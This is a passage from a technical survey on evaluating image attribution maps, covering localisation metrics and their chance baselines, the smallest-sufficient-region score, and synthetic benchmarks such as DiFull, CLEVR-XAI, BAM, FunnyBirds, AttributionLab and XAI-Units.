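| Pointing game | The highest-scoring pixel with the bird | Hit |
| Relevance mass accuracy | The attribution on the bird with the total | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | The three highest-scoring pixels with the bird | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Box overlap, threshold at half the maximum | A box over pixels 1 to 4 with the bird | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The score of 3 lies outside the bird. It lowers the mass and rank accuracy and does not affect the pointing game, but it improves the box overlap. Without it, the box would cover only the first pixel, and the overlap would fall to 1/3.

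### What a map with no information scores

Suppose that the bird fills 60 per cent of a photograph and the map gives every pixel the same score. The map's relevance mass accuracy is 0.6, although it contains no information. If ties are broken at random, the pointing game gives a hit 60 per cent of the time and the rank accuracy averages 0.6. The box covers the whole photograph, so the overlap is also 0.6, which counts as a success.

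This is a practical problem because many photographs show one large object near the centre. On ImageNet's validation photographs, Dabkowski and Gal found that a box around the whole image passed the overlap test 40.3 per cent of the time, and a central box covering half the image passed 53.7 per cent.

Each of these scores therefore needs a chance baseline. *SVD-Fusion CAM* divides the relevance mass accuracy by the region's share of the image and calls the result lift. A uniform map has a lift of 1, whatever the object's size. In the ten-pixel example, the lift is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3.

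Lift gives all objects the same chance level but not the same maximum. A perfect map has a lift of 1.67 for an object that fills 60 per cent of the image, and 50 for one that fills 2 per cent. Average lifts are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different object sizes. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of breast X-rays, uses a related score that compares the attribution per pixel in a lesion with that in the rest of the breast. The score's maximum still rises as lesions shrink, so the analysis also adjusts for lesion size. The score leaves out the area around the breast, which is sensible because almost any map that avoids the empty background would otherwise score better than chance.

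Object size also affects which maps score well on overlap. *SVD-Fusion CAM* compares attribution methods on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs whose annotated objects fill 44 per cent of the image on average. The paper's own method had a median lift of 1.71 and a mean IoU of 26 per cent. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a lower lift of 1.40 but a higher IoU of 43 per cent, since a spread-out map covers more of a large box. For objects that filled less than a tenth of the image, the paper's more concentrated maps had the highest IoU.

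### Small objects and coarse maps

A map can miss a small object because the map is too coarse. Many Grad-CAM maps have 7 × 7 cells, so an object that fills 2 per cent of the image is about the size of one cell. The enlarged map peaks at the centre of a cell. If the object lies between two centres, the peak falls outside it and counts as a miss, even when the cells it overlaps have the highest values.

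*SVD-Fusion CAM* estimates that an object should span at least two cells in each direction, or about 8 per cent of the image on a 7 × 7 grid. The paper tested this by adding a finer layer to the map. Pointing accuracy on PASCAL VOC rose by 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5 per cent of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those covering more than a third.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) makes coarse and fine maps easier to compare by counting a peak within 15 pixels of the object as a hit. This margin also raises the chance level. For an object of 30 × 30 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, it enlarges the target to 60 × 60 pixels, from 1.8 to 7.2 per cent of the image area.

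Other misses have little to do with the attribution method's accuracy:

- **The classifier may not have detected the object.** *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) found that the classifier's output was very small for some of the objects in the test. A map for such an object has almost no prediction to explain.
- **The map may have no single peak.** *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) finds masks of a fixed area in which every pixel is either in or out. To play the pointing game, it had to add up masks of four sizes and blur the sum, so the result partly depends on this conversion.

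### Regions that are enough and regions that must go

A map can score a hit in the pointing game however much else it highlights. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* suggests that RISE does well at pointing even though its maps are too diffuse. Concision should therefore be measured separately, and a useful measure should check whether the small region still contains enough information for the model to make its prediction.

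Dabkowski and Gal define two such regions:

- The **smallest sufficient region** is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification by itself.
- The **smallest destroying region** is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

The sufficient region and the destroying region can differ greatly in size. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a photograph of seals, the sufficient region shows only part of one seal, including its face and whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier is more than 90 per cent confident. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for seals. Dabkowski and Gal want a map whose region fits both definitions well.

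Finding either region by masking the image can go wrong. They show a mask that changes a photograph almost imperceptibly, yet the classifier no longer recognises the tabby cat in it. Their metric therefore crops the image instead:

1. Draw the tightest rectangle that contains everything the map marks as important.
2. Crop the image to this rectangle and stretch the crop to the classifier's input size.
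3. Record the crop's share of the original image, $a$, and the probability that the classifier gives the class on the crop, $p$.

The score is

$$s = \log\big(\max(a, 0.05)\big) - \log(p)$$

and lower is better. The floor of 0.05 keeps very small crops from dominating. With natural logarithms, three cases work out as follows:

| Crop | $a$ | $p$ | Calculation | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the image | 0.20 | 0.90 | −1.609 + 0.105 | −1.50 |
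| The whole image | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 + 0.051 | 0.05 |
| A tiny crop | 0.02 | 0.50 | −2.996 + 0.693 | −2.30 |

The whole image gives the highest probability but the worst score, because the map has not narrowed down the region. The tiny crop gets the best score, although the classifier gives a probability of only 0.5. Above the floor, the score equals $\log(a/p)$, so halving the crop's area offsets halving the probability. Even with a probability of 0.23, the tiny crop would score better than the first case. The metric can thus favour a region that does not allow a confident classification, even though the definition of a sufficient region requires one. Reporting $p$ next to $s$ would reveal this.

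Because the metric uses a rectangle, it can also score scattered evidence as if it were extensive. Two small patches in opposite corners need a crop of the whole image, and a single stray pixel above the threshold can have the same effect. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) still uses the metric, but calculates it at 20 thresholds, from zero to 95 per cent of the map's highest weight, so the result depends less on one arbitrary threshold.

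The metric's main advantage over box overlap is that it queries the model. Box overlap compares a map with an annotation, so any classifier with the same map would get the same result. For the polar bear classifier that relies on snow, a crop containing only snow would score well on the metric but have no overlap with the bear.

However, $p$ depends on more than how much evidence is left, because cropping also magnifies the object, distorts its shape and removes distractions. Dabkowski and Gal's averages give a $-\log(p)$ of 1.37 for whole ImageNet photographs and about 1.34 for crops of the central half, so discarding half of each photograph slightly improved the classifier's average result.

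### The localisation errors of 2017

Dabkowski and Gal used box overlap and their own metric to evaluate a masking model, a second network that they trained to produce maps for a classifier in one pass. They gave it the correct label, kept the part of the mask above 0.5 and counted an error when the IoU with every annotated box was 0.5 or less. The classifier was GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014:

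| Map or box | Localisation error | Average $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated boxes | 0.0% | 0.284 |
| Masking model | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Excitation Backprop | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Central box | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |

The averages are positive because a few failures add large values. If the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.001 on one crop, that image alone adds 6.9 to the sum. The average therefore depends on the classifier's mistakes as well as on the maps.

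The errors are now mainly of historical interest, but the central box is still a useful comparison. It did better than LRP, whose error was 57.8 per cent, and class activation mapping (the predecessor of Grad-CAM), whose error was 48.1 per cent. A fixed box cannot reflect what any classifier used, so these results do not show that either method's map was less faithful than the box.

The masking model had an advantage on the new metric because its training rewarded small regions that preserve the class probability. Its low localisation error also may not show that it explains the classifier, since it contains a network trained on ImageNet and can recognise objects itself. When Dabkowski and Gal always requested the correct class during training, the model learned to ignore the request and mask the dominant object. They corrected this by sometimes requesting a class absent from the image, for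 which the right mask is empty. The model then learned to respond to the requested class, but a model could still score well by outlining the requested object without explaining the classifier. They acknowledge that the masking model might have biases of its own.

### Recent measures of compactness

The simplest measure of concision is the share of the image that a map highlights. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, call this the attribution area. Their search adds patches to a blank image until the classifier's confidence is high enough, to approximate a smallest sufficient region. They retrained a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to rely on the same evidence after an image is flipped or rotated. The area fell from 55 to 31 per cent of the image, and the pointing score rose from 0.82 to 0.89.

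The comparison used the same attribution method throughout, so the smaller area reflects a change in the classifier. The size of the change is uncertain, because the paper also gives areas of 37 and 24 per cent with the same pointing score. Jiao and colleagues use an unusual pointing score that counts a hit whenever the region overlaps the annotated box at all, so a region covering the whole image would always count as a hit. In one version of their training, the region covered 81 per cent of the image and had a pointing score of 0.92, the highest of the seven versions they compared.

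Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, introduced Compact IoU because large highlighted regions can inflate ordinary overlap scores. If $B$ is the highlighted region and $M$ the annotated one, then

$$\text{C-IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B|}$$

The denominator leaves out the part of the object that the map misses, so Compact IoU measures precision, the share of the highlighted region that lies on the object. A region that covers a quarter of an object and nothing else has an IoU of 0.25 and a Compact IoU of 1. A single pixel on the object also has a Compact IoU of 1, although its IoU is almost zero. Compact IoU prevents large regions from scoring well but gives no credit for finding more of the evidence.

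Their experiments show that the choice of measure can change how models rank. They tested models that first predict named concepts, such as "horns", and then use these to predict the class. On maps of the concepts, their model had a Compact IoU of 44.6 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent for the closest competitor. By ordinary IoU, the competitor was slightly ahead, with 17.1 per cent against 16.2. On maps of the class, every model scored below 0.5 per cent on both measures, which is too low to support a ranking.

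Neither area nor Compact IoU can replace a test of the model's output, because a map can be very small and still wrong. Some output tests keep only the highlighted part of an image and measure the drop in class probability. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a map that highlights everything does perfectly on such a test, because the image stays intact. The paper therefore supports combining the drop with the active share of the map and a check of whether the map stays similar when researchers recompute it on the masked image.

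Other measures describe how evenly the attribution is spread, without a threshold. The Gini index is 0 when all pixels have the same score and approaches 1 when one pixel has all the attribution. Histogram entropy applies the complexity formula of Hedström and colleagues to a map's 256 grey levels. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that these measures can rank methods differently. The Gini index gave better scores to maps with a few extreme spikes, even when the rest of the map was noisy, while entropy gave better scores to maps with little background noise.

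A map can have low entropy even if it highlights a large region. A map that highlights 1 per cent of the pixels in white and leaves the rest black has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and so does one that highlights 99 per cent.

### Larger models and localisation

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (May 2026) tested whether more accurate models have maps that fit objects better. They used 11 networks with 6.9 to 303 million parameters. They trained seven ResNets and DenseNets from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained networks, including two Vision Transformers.

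The networks learned three two-class tasks from photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. Experts had outlined the infection in one set of X-rays and the collapsed part of the lung (pneumothorax) in the other. Cedro and Chlebus applied five attribution methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, and feature permutation, which swaps patches between images. They trained every network three times and evaluated maps for 200 test images each time.

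Ninety statistical tests compared network sizes within three families, across three datasets, five methods and two scores. The largest network came first in only 11 of the 42 tests with a significant difference. Chance would put it first in 25 per cent of comparisons between four networks, and more often with fewer networks, so the observed 26 per cent is no sign of an advantage. Most differences were also small. Earlier training had no consistent effect either. It helped in 15 of 60 tests, did not help in another 15 and had no significant effect in the other 30.

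One of the scores was relevance rank accuracy, whose chance level is roughly the average share of the image that the annotation covers:

| Dataset | Chance level | Range of rank accuracy | Best result divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 | 1.5 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 | 2.1 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 | 2.4 |

Cedro and Chlebus describe the pet maps as the best and the pneumothorax scores as close to zero. Relative to chance, however, the pneumothorax maps score higher than the pet maps, so the raw scores should not be used to compare the datasets. This does not make the pneumothorax maps good, since a perfect score on that dataset would be about 70 times the chance level.

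Their second score, Dual-Polarity Precision, averages the share of positive attribution inside the annotation and the share of negative attribution outside it. For a random map with both signs, the two shares add up to 1, so the chance level is 0.5, and most methods scored almost exactly that. Cedro and Chlebus give a baseline of 0 for methods with no negative scores, such as Grad-CAM. But a uniform positive map would score about 0.15 on pets, which is half of the annotation's share of the image. Grad-CAM's scores of 0.16 to 0.23 on pets are therefore closer to chance than they appear against a baseline of 0.

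Most of the networks distinguished the pets almost perfectly, so poor classification alone does not explain the weak agreement. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the pneumothorax networks may rely on evidence outside the annotated area, but noisy maps would give the same scores. The study supports its claim that larger networks' maps do not agree better with annotations, but it does not show whether those maps are less faithful.

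### Evidence in the background

A classifier can predict a class without using the object that gives the class its name. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from recognising cars by the highway behind them.

A map can therefore get a perfect localisation score while being wrong about what the classifier used. Suppose that a car contributes 7 points to a class score and the highway contributes 3. A map that shows these contributions correctly has a relevance mass accuracy of 0.7. A map that assigns all relevance to the car scores 1.0, even though the classifier also depends on the highway. Nobody can correct for this without already knowing the true contributions.

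*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) openly states the usual premise about how a model ought to work, which is that it should classify an image by concentrating on the object rather than the background.

A classifier's use of the background isn't always a fault. Dabkowski and Gal's masks for "ski" and "bearskin" covered more than the object, apparently because the classifier needed the surroundings to recognise the object. Similarly, *SVD-Fusion CAM* suggests that a classifier of brain scans may use the swelling around a tumour, outside the tumour's outline.

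Even when the classifier uses only the object, box overlap can also give a faithful map a low score, because a high score requires the map to cover the object's full extent. The seal's face and whiskers were enough for Dabkowski and Gal's classifier, so a faithful and concise map of that evidence would overlap poorly with a box around the whole seal. The pointing game and relevance mass accuracy are fairer here because they don't require the map to fill the region.

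### When the comparison is informative

Localisation tests are attractive partly because they need only one map per image, with no retraining or edited photographs, so a model's odd response to blank patches cannot affect the result. Their main drawback is that the images must be annotated. Several standard datasets already include bounding boxes, but Cedro and Chlebus note that large image datasets rarely include detailed outlines.

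The tests are much more informative when researchers have separate evidence that the classifier uses the object. Mucsányi and colleagues describe ways to check this, such as changing the background, deleting the object, or combining objects with backgrounds from other classes. If a car classifier stays accurate on new backgrounds and fails when the car is removed, a map that puts most of its attribution on the road is probably wrong. These checks use edited images, but researchers need to run them only once per classifier, not once per attribution method. However, the checks measure average behaviour, so the classifier may still rely on the background in a particular photograph. Researchers can also ensure that the classifier relies on a known region by constructing images in which only that region can reveal the class.

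Photographs with several objects allow a useful comparison even without such checks. *There and Back Again* (2020) reports the pointing game separately for difficult images, where the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a map that always marks the centre or the most prominent animal can be right for only one of the two classes. The comparison also requires a weaker assumption, since the classifier may use some background as long as its strongest evidence for "cat" is on the cat. This assumption can fail when one object is evidence for another, as a saddled horse is for a rider.

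## Scenes built so that the usable evidence is known

Researchers can make links like the one between a saddled horse and its rider less likely by assembling the scene themselves, and they can rule them out by also controlling the network.

### The grid pointing game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced the grid pointing game in 2021. Researchers tile $n \times n$ photographs, each from a different class, and compute a map for one of those classes. The score for cell $i$ is its share of the positive attribution:

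$$\text{Score}_i = \frac{M_i}{M_1 + M_2 + \dots + M_{n^2}}$$

Here $M_i$ is the sum of the positive pixel scores in cell $i$. This is relevance mass accuracy with a whole cell as the reference region, so it requires no object annotations. A uniform map scores $1/n^2$, so the chance level is 0.25 for every 2 × 2 grid, regardless of object size.

Rao and colleagues fill their grids only with photographs that the network classifies with at least 99 per cent confidence, so each cell should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. But two breeds of dog share features, and the network processes the whole grid at once, so a dog in one cell can add to the class score of a dog in another. If the first dog adds 6 points to the score for its own breed and the second adds 2 to the same score, a faithful map scores 0.75, while a map that wrongly leaves out the second dog scores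 1.

### DiFull: cutting the connections

DiFull removes this uncertainty by changing how the network is connected. Rao and colleagues pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each cell its own classification head (the final part of the network, which turns features into class scores). The score from the top-left head then depends only on the top-left photograph, so any attribution elsewhere is wrong.

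In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) note that blanking out the other photographs would not give this guarantee, because the blank patches could still affect the score.

The top-left and bottom-right photographs in DiFull show the same class. This catches methods that highlight whatever resembles the class, whether or not the network used it. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG11 and ResNet18:

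| Method | Attribution in disconnected cells | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Almost none | The backward signal has no connection to follow |
| Occlusion (covers one small square at a time) | Almost none | Covering a disconnected cell cannot change the score |
| Grad-CAM | High in the cell that repeats the class | It averages the gradient over the whole grid |
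| RISE | High in about half the images | Pixels get credit for sharing a random mask with real evidence |

Grad-CAM can attribute a score to cells that don't affect it. Suppose a single filter detects butterflies, and its activation is 1 in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which both show butterflies, and 0 in the other two. The gradient of the top-left score is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to ¼ and multiplies every activation by that average, so both butterflies get ¼ and the localisation score is 0.5. Multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell gives the top-left butterfly 1 and the other 0, for a perfect score.

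This fault matters only when a network's class score weights some positions more than others. If it weights them all equally, the gradient is the same everywhere and averaging it changes nothing. Rao and colleagues suggest that the problem could arise in practice with networks that have learned to rely on one fixed part of the image.

Passing DiFull is weak evidence, especially for methods that work backwards through the network, because their design almost guarantees that they pass. Guided Backpropagation passes even though its maps hardly differ between classes. A map that marked only the sky above a cat would still get a perfect score, as long as that sky was inside the permitted cell. Rao and colleagues therefore call DiFull a coarse sanity check, necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

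They also tested a less artificial version, DiPart, which keeps the separate heads but lets the filters overlap neighbouring cells. The results were very similar. Since DiPart still has a separate head for each cell, it does not show how often Grad-CAM makes this mistake in an ordinary network.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, from the final convolutional layer to the class score. The gradient and Integrated Gradients usually explain the whole network, down to the pixels, which is harder. To compare them fairly, Rao and colleagues treat the lower layers as preprocessing and apply each method to the remaining layers. They can then compute every method's map at the image, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer.

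In the grid pointing game, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance when applied at the input image, but localised about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the final layer. Grad-CAM's median score at the input image was below that of a uniform map. Much of its usual advantage therefore comes from having less of the network to explain. The 2023 paper found the same pattern in seven convolutional networks.

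In some of these networks, the methods agree at the final layer because they perform the same calculation. Suppose the network averages each final feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ positions and then applies a linear layer:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

The gradient is the same at every position, so Grad-CAM's average is also $w_k/Z$. Its map is then gradient times activation, summed over the filters, with negative values set to zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result. ResNets have this structure, so agreement between the methods on ResNets does not independently confirm any of them. Agreement on VGG networks is more informative because they lack this structure.

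Blurring also closed much of the gap. Rao and colleagues used a kernel 257 pixels wide to blur Integrated Gradients maps computed at the input image, on grids of 448 × 448 pixels. On VGG11, the blurred maps beat Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring can help because nearby positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose four pixels in the correct cell score 5, −3, 4 and −2, and four in another cell score 5, −5, 4 and −4. The correct cell has half of the positive attribution. After averaging within each cell, the scores are 1 and 0, so the correct cell has all of it.

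The same blur did not help gradient times input on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues blame batch normalisation, which centres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of their contributions. Blurring also stopped helping on VGG11 when they used a version with batch normalisation.

LRP had the highest scores overall in the 2023 paper, but only under some rules. A version that passes relevance only along positive contributions in most convolutional layers localised well at every depth. Versions that gave positive contributions little or no extra weight localised poorly at the input image. Rao and colleagues explain that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs of the final layer's map back to the image. The good score may therefore reflect where evidence appears in the final layer, while the map omits part of the network's computation. They also show that rewriting the network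 in an equivalent form can make LRP give high attribution to pixels that have no influence on the network's score.

### CLEVR-XAI: questions about objects

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek use questions to determine which part of an image a network needs. Each of their 10,000 computer-generated images shows between three and ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface. The network receives an image with a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the reference region is the area inside that sphere's outline. A question about a different object in the same image has a different reference region, so a map that always marks the most prominent object does badly.

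There are 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones. The network answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. The first two columns below show the average relevance mass accuracy on those, for the object in question and for all objects together. The last column divides the first by the second, as a rough measure of how well each method picks out the right object.

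| Method | Share on the target object | Share on all objects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Integrated Gradients avoids the background well but is no better than the gradient at choosing between objects, partly because of its baseline. The best results came from a baseline with the average colour of the training images, which is close to the grey of the surface. The surface therefore gets almost no attribution whatever the network does, like the black background of the MNIST digits. With a black baseline, the share on the target fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

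Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same questions on which they report results. The figures are therefore the best each method could do, and a user without the answers would probably do worse. Grad-CAM's low score is partly due to its low resolution, since the score rose to 0.29 when the target covered at least 1,000 pixels.

The test assumes that the network bases its answer on the object that the question is about. To check this, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with just the questions about an object's colour, which is visible only on the object itself. The scores hardly changed, at 0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients. However, the network also has to find the tiny cyan sphere, and it may do so by ruling out the other objects, so some attribution on them could be correct. The outlines also exclude shadows, which could help the network recognise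 a shape.

### BAM: one image, two labels

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) changes what the network has to learn. Its dataset, BAM, consists of 100,000 images made by pasting an object, such as a dog or a backpack, at a random place in a scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. There are ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of each combination. The object and the scene therefore give no information about each other.

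Each image has an object label and a scene label, so researchers can train one network to name objects and another to name scenes. For a bedroom with a dog in it, the map should mark the dog for the first network and the room for the second, whereas an edge detector would give the same picture for both.

Yang and Kim also vary how informative an object is. They paste dogs into one of the ten scene classes, then two, and so on up to all ten, and label the images by scene. A dog identifies the class when only one class contains dogs, and becomes less informative as more classes do, until it is useless at all ten. The attribution on the dog should fall as well. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes BAM's scores as contrasts of this sort, either between two models on one image or between two inputs.

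Comparing attributions between the scene network and the object network does not require an exact reference region. The scene network may respond slightly to a dog even if the dog does not help it classify the scene, so a small amount of attribution to the dog is not necessarily a mistake. But the dog should receive less attribution for the scene network than for the object network.

*Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021) used BAM to compare its own method, SITE, with established ones. SITE's maps highlighted the object or the scene, whichever the label referred to. Most of the other methods did as well only on transformed images like those in training. The evidence is a set of example maps, which is not enough to rank the methods.

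### FunnyBirds: removing a beak

An outline shows where the evidence is, but not how much each part of it matters. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) therefore uses cartoon birds with five removable parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The parts come in several versions, giving 2,592 possible combinations. The dataset uses 50 of these as species and has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

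Removing a part produces a complete image of a bird without, for example, a beak. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images and trained the network to accept every species that matched the remaining parts. The network has therefore been trained on birds with missing parts, which meets the condition that Madsen and colleagues set for a valid intervention. Unlike remove-and-retrain, this approach does not need a second network.

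To measure a part's importance, Hesse and colleagues remove it and record the fall in the class score. They then add up the attribution on each part and compute the rank correlation between the two lists. They rescale it so that 0.5 means no correlation. Converted back to the usual scale, where that value is 0, their results are:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
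| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

No method did well on every network, and the methods ranked differently depending on the network. The highest correlation among all 24 combinations of method and network was 0.58, for RISE on the Vision Transformer.

The methods were better at telling species apart. For each bird, Hesse and colleagues chose two other species that each shared a different pair of parts with it. They then checked whether each species' map gave more attribution to the pair that species shared with the bird. Integrated Gradients was right in 91 to 98 per cent of these comparisons. Grad-CAM was right in 93 per cent on VGG16 but only 48 per cent on the Vision Transformer, no better than guessing.

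Averaged over the three networks, Integrated Gradients had the best overall score of the methods that work with any network. The best single result came from BagNet, a network that classifies small patches independently and adds up the outputs. Its structure closely matches what an attribution map can represent.

The low correlations may be partly due to the reference. Removing one part at a time suits a network that adds up separate evidence from each part. If either the wings or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one barely changes the network's output, even though a map that marks both is reasonable. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the real network need not process parts individually. They suggest that the low scores reflect either poor methods or the limits of what any attribution map can show.

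They checked separately that the networks' class scores depended little on the background. In nearly all the networks, removing a background object lowered the class score by less than 5 per cent at least 99 times out of 100.

### AttributionLab: setting the weights by hand

A network can solve a synthetic task in a way that its designers did not intend. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the objects near the edge, but with only the central objects it did no better than guessing. A reference region that included the central objects would therefore have been wrong. Two training images are too few to show how often this happens in a large dataset, but they are enough to show that perfect accuracy does not prove that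 a network uses all the evidence provided.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network counts the pixels of each colour in an image and names the most common colour, leaving out the background. It detects a particular brightness $N$ with ReLUs:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

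For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $N = 5$, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel matches a colour when its red, green and blue values all match. Convolutional layers add up the matches, so every pixel of a coloured patch matters equally. Because the output is a probability, pixels of competing colours count as evidence against the class.

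A method passes if its $F_1$ score is at least 0.5. This score combines the share of attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the attribution map recovers.

- **Integrated Gradients and Occlusion** passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when it was black.
- **LIME** passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into patches.
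- **DeepSHAP**, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs. It failed on positive and negative evidence separately, because it mixed both signs within a single patch.
- **Grad-CAM** passed on positive evidence, after Zhang and colleagues blurred the reference to suit its coarse maps.

The pass mark is arbitrary. One version of LIME passed at 0.5 and failed at 0.6.

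Knowing the correct answer also lets researchers evaluate other tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by insertion, by deletion and by agreement with the correct answer. They did this for two networks, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. The rank correlation between insertion and agreement with the correct answer was 0.42 for the first network and 0.02 for the second. For deletion, it was 0.61 and 0.47. Unfamiliar inputs clearly make these tests less reliable, but insertion was a poor guide even when the network ignored unfamiliar colours.

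This certainty requires an unusual network. Between whole numbers, $I_N$ rises from 0 at $N-1$ to 1 at $N$ and falls back to 0 at $N+1$, so it has no well-defined gradient at $N$, the brightness it detects. A trained network would rarely respond to one brightness out of 256 but not to either of its neighbours. Methods that use gradients may therefore do worse here than on ordinary networks.

### XAI-Units: one behaviour at a time

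Software engineers use unit tests to check small pieces of a program separately. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attribution by pairing small tables of artificial data with hand-built networks that each have one kind of behaviour. The figures below are mean squared errors against the expected scores, so lower is better. They can be compared within a row but not between rows.

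| Behaviour | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | Shapley value sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| A value of zero matters | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 3.287 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

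Several of the failures have simple causes. Gradient times input always gives a value of zero no attribution, even when the zero is informative, as it would be for a patient's heart rate. When one feature cancels another and so switches off a hidden unit, the gradient becomes zero and both features seem irrelevant. Shapley value sampling does better because it tries many combinations of features.

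Some of the smaller errors may be differences of convention. Lee and colleagues derive the expected scores by replacing inputs with a baseline value. Suppose an output is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so a score of 1 for each is defensible, but so is the Shapley value of ½ for each, which makes the scores add up to the output.

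The tests can also expose faulty software. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a task where it should have scored zero. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong case. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Such a test might also have caught the bug in the 2018 randomisation experiments.

XAI-Units also includes images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, but uses trained rather than hand-built networks for them. When the background was uninformative, three gradient-based methods put 94 to 96 per cent of the attribution on the foreground for a convolutional network, but only 68 to 71 per cent for a Vision Transformer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer draws more on distant parts of the image. The methods may also work less well on transformers, an ambiguity the hand-built networks were meant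 to remove. Neither network had fully learned the task, as their average accuracy was only 86 and 82 per cent respectively.

### From simple scenes to photographs

Zhang and colleagues argue that a method which fails in a simple, controlled setting cannot be relied on elsewhere. This is a fair objection to the claim that a method works on every network of a given type, since one counterexample refutes it. It is less persuasive for a particular network, because the method may fail only under conditions that the network does not meet. Success in these scenes is an even less reliable guide to performance on photographs, which contain textures, overlapping objects and useful context that the scenes leave out.

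Some evidence suggests that realism matters less than one might expect. Hesse and colleagues tried real photographs as backgrounds and added texture to the birds' parts, and their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore both. They still recommend also testing methods on natural images. Zhang and colleagues found mixed signs in DeepSHAP maps of ImageNet photographs too, although they show only examples.

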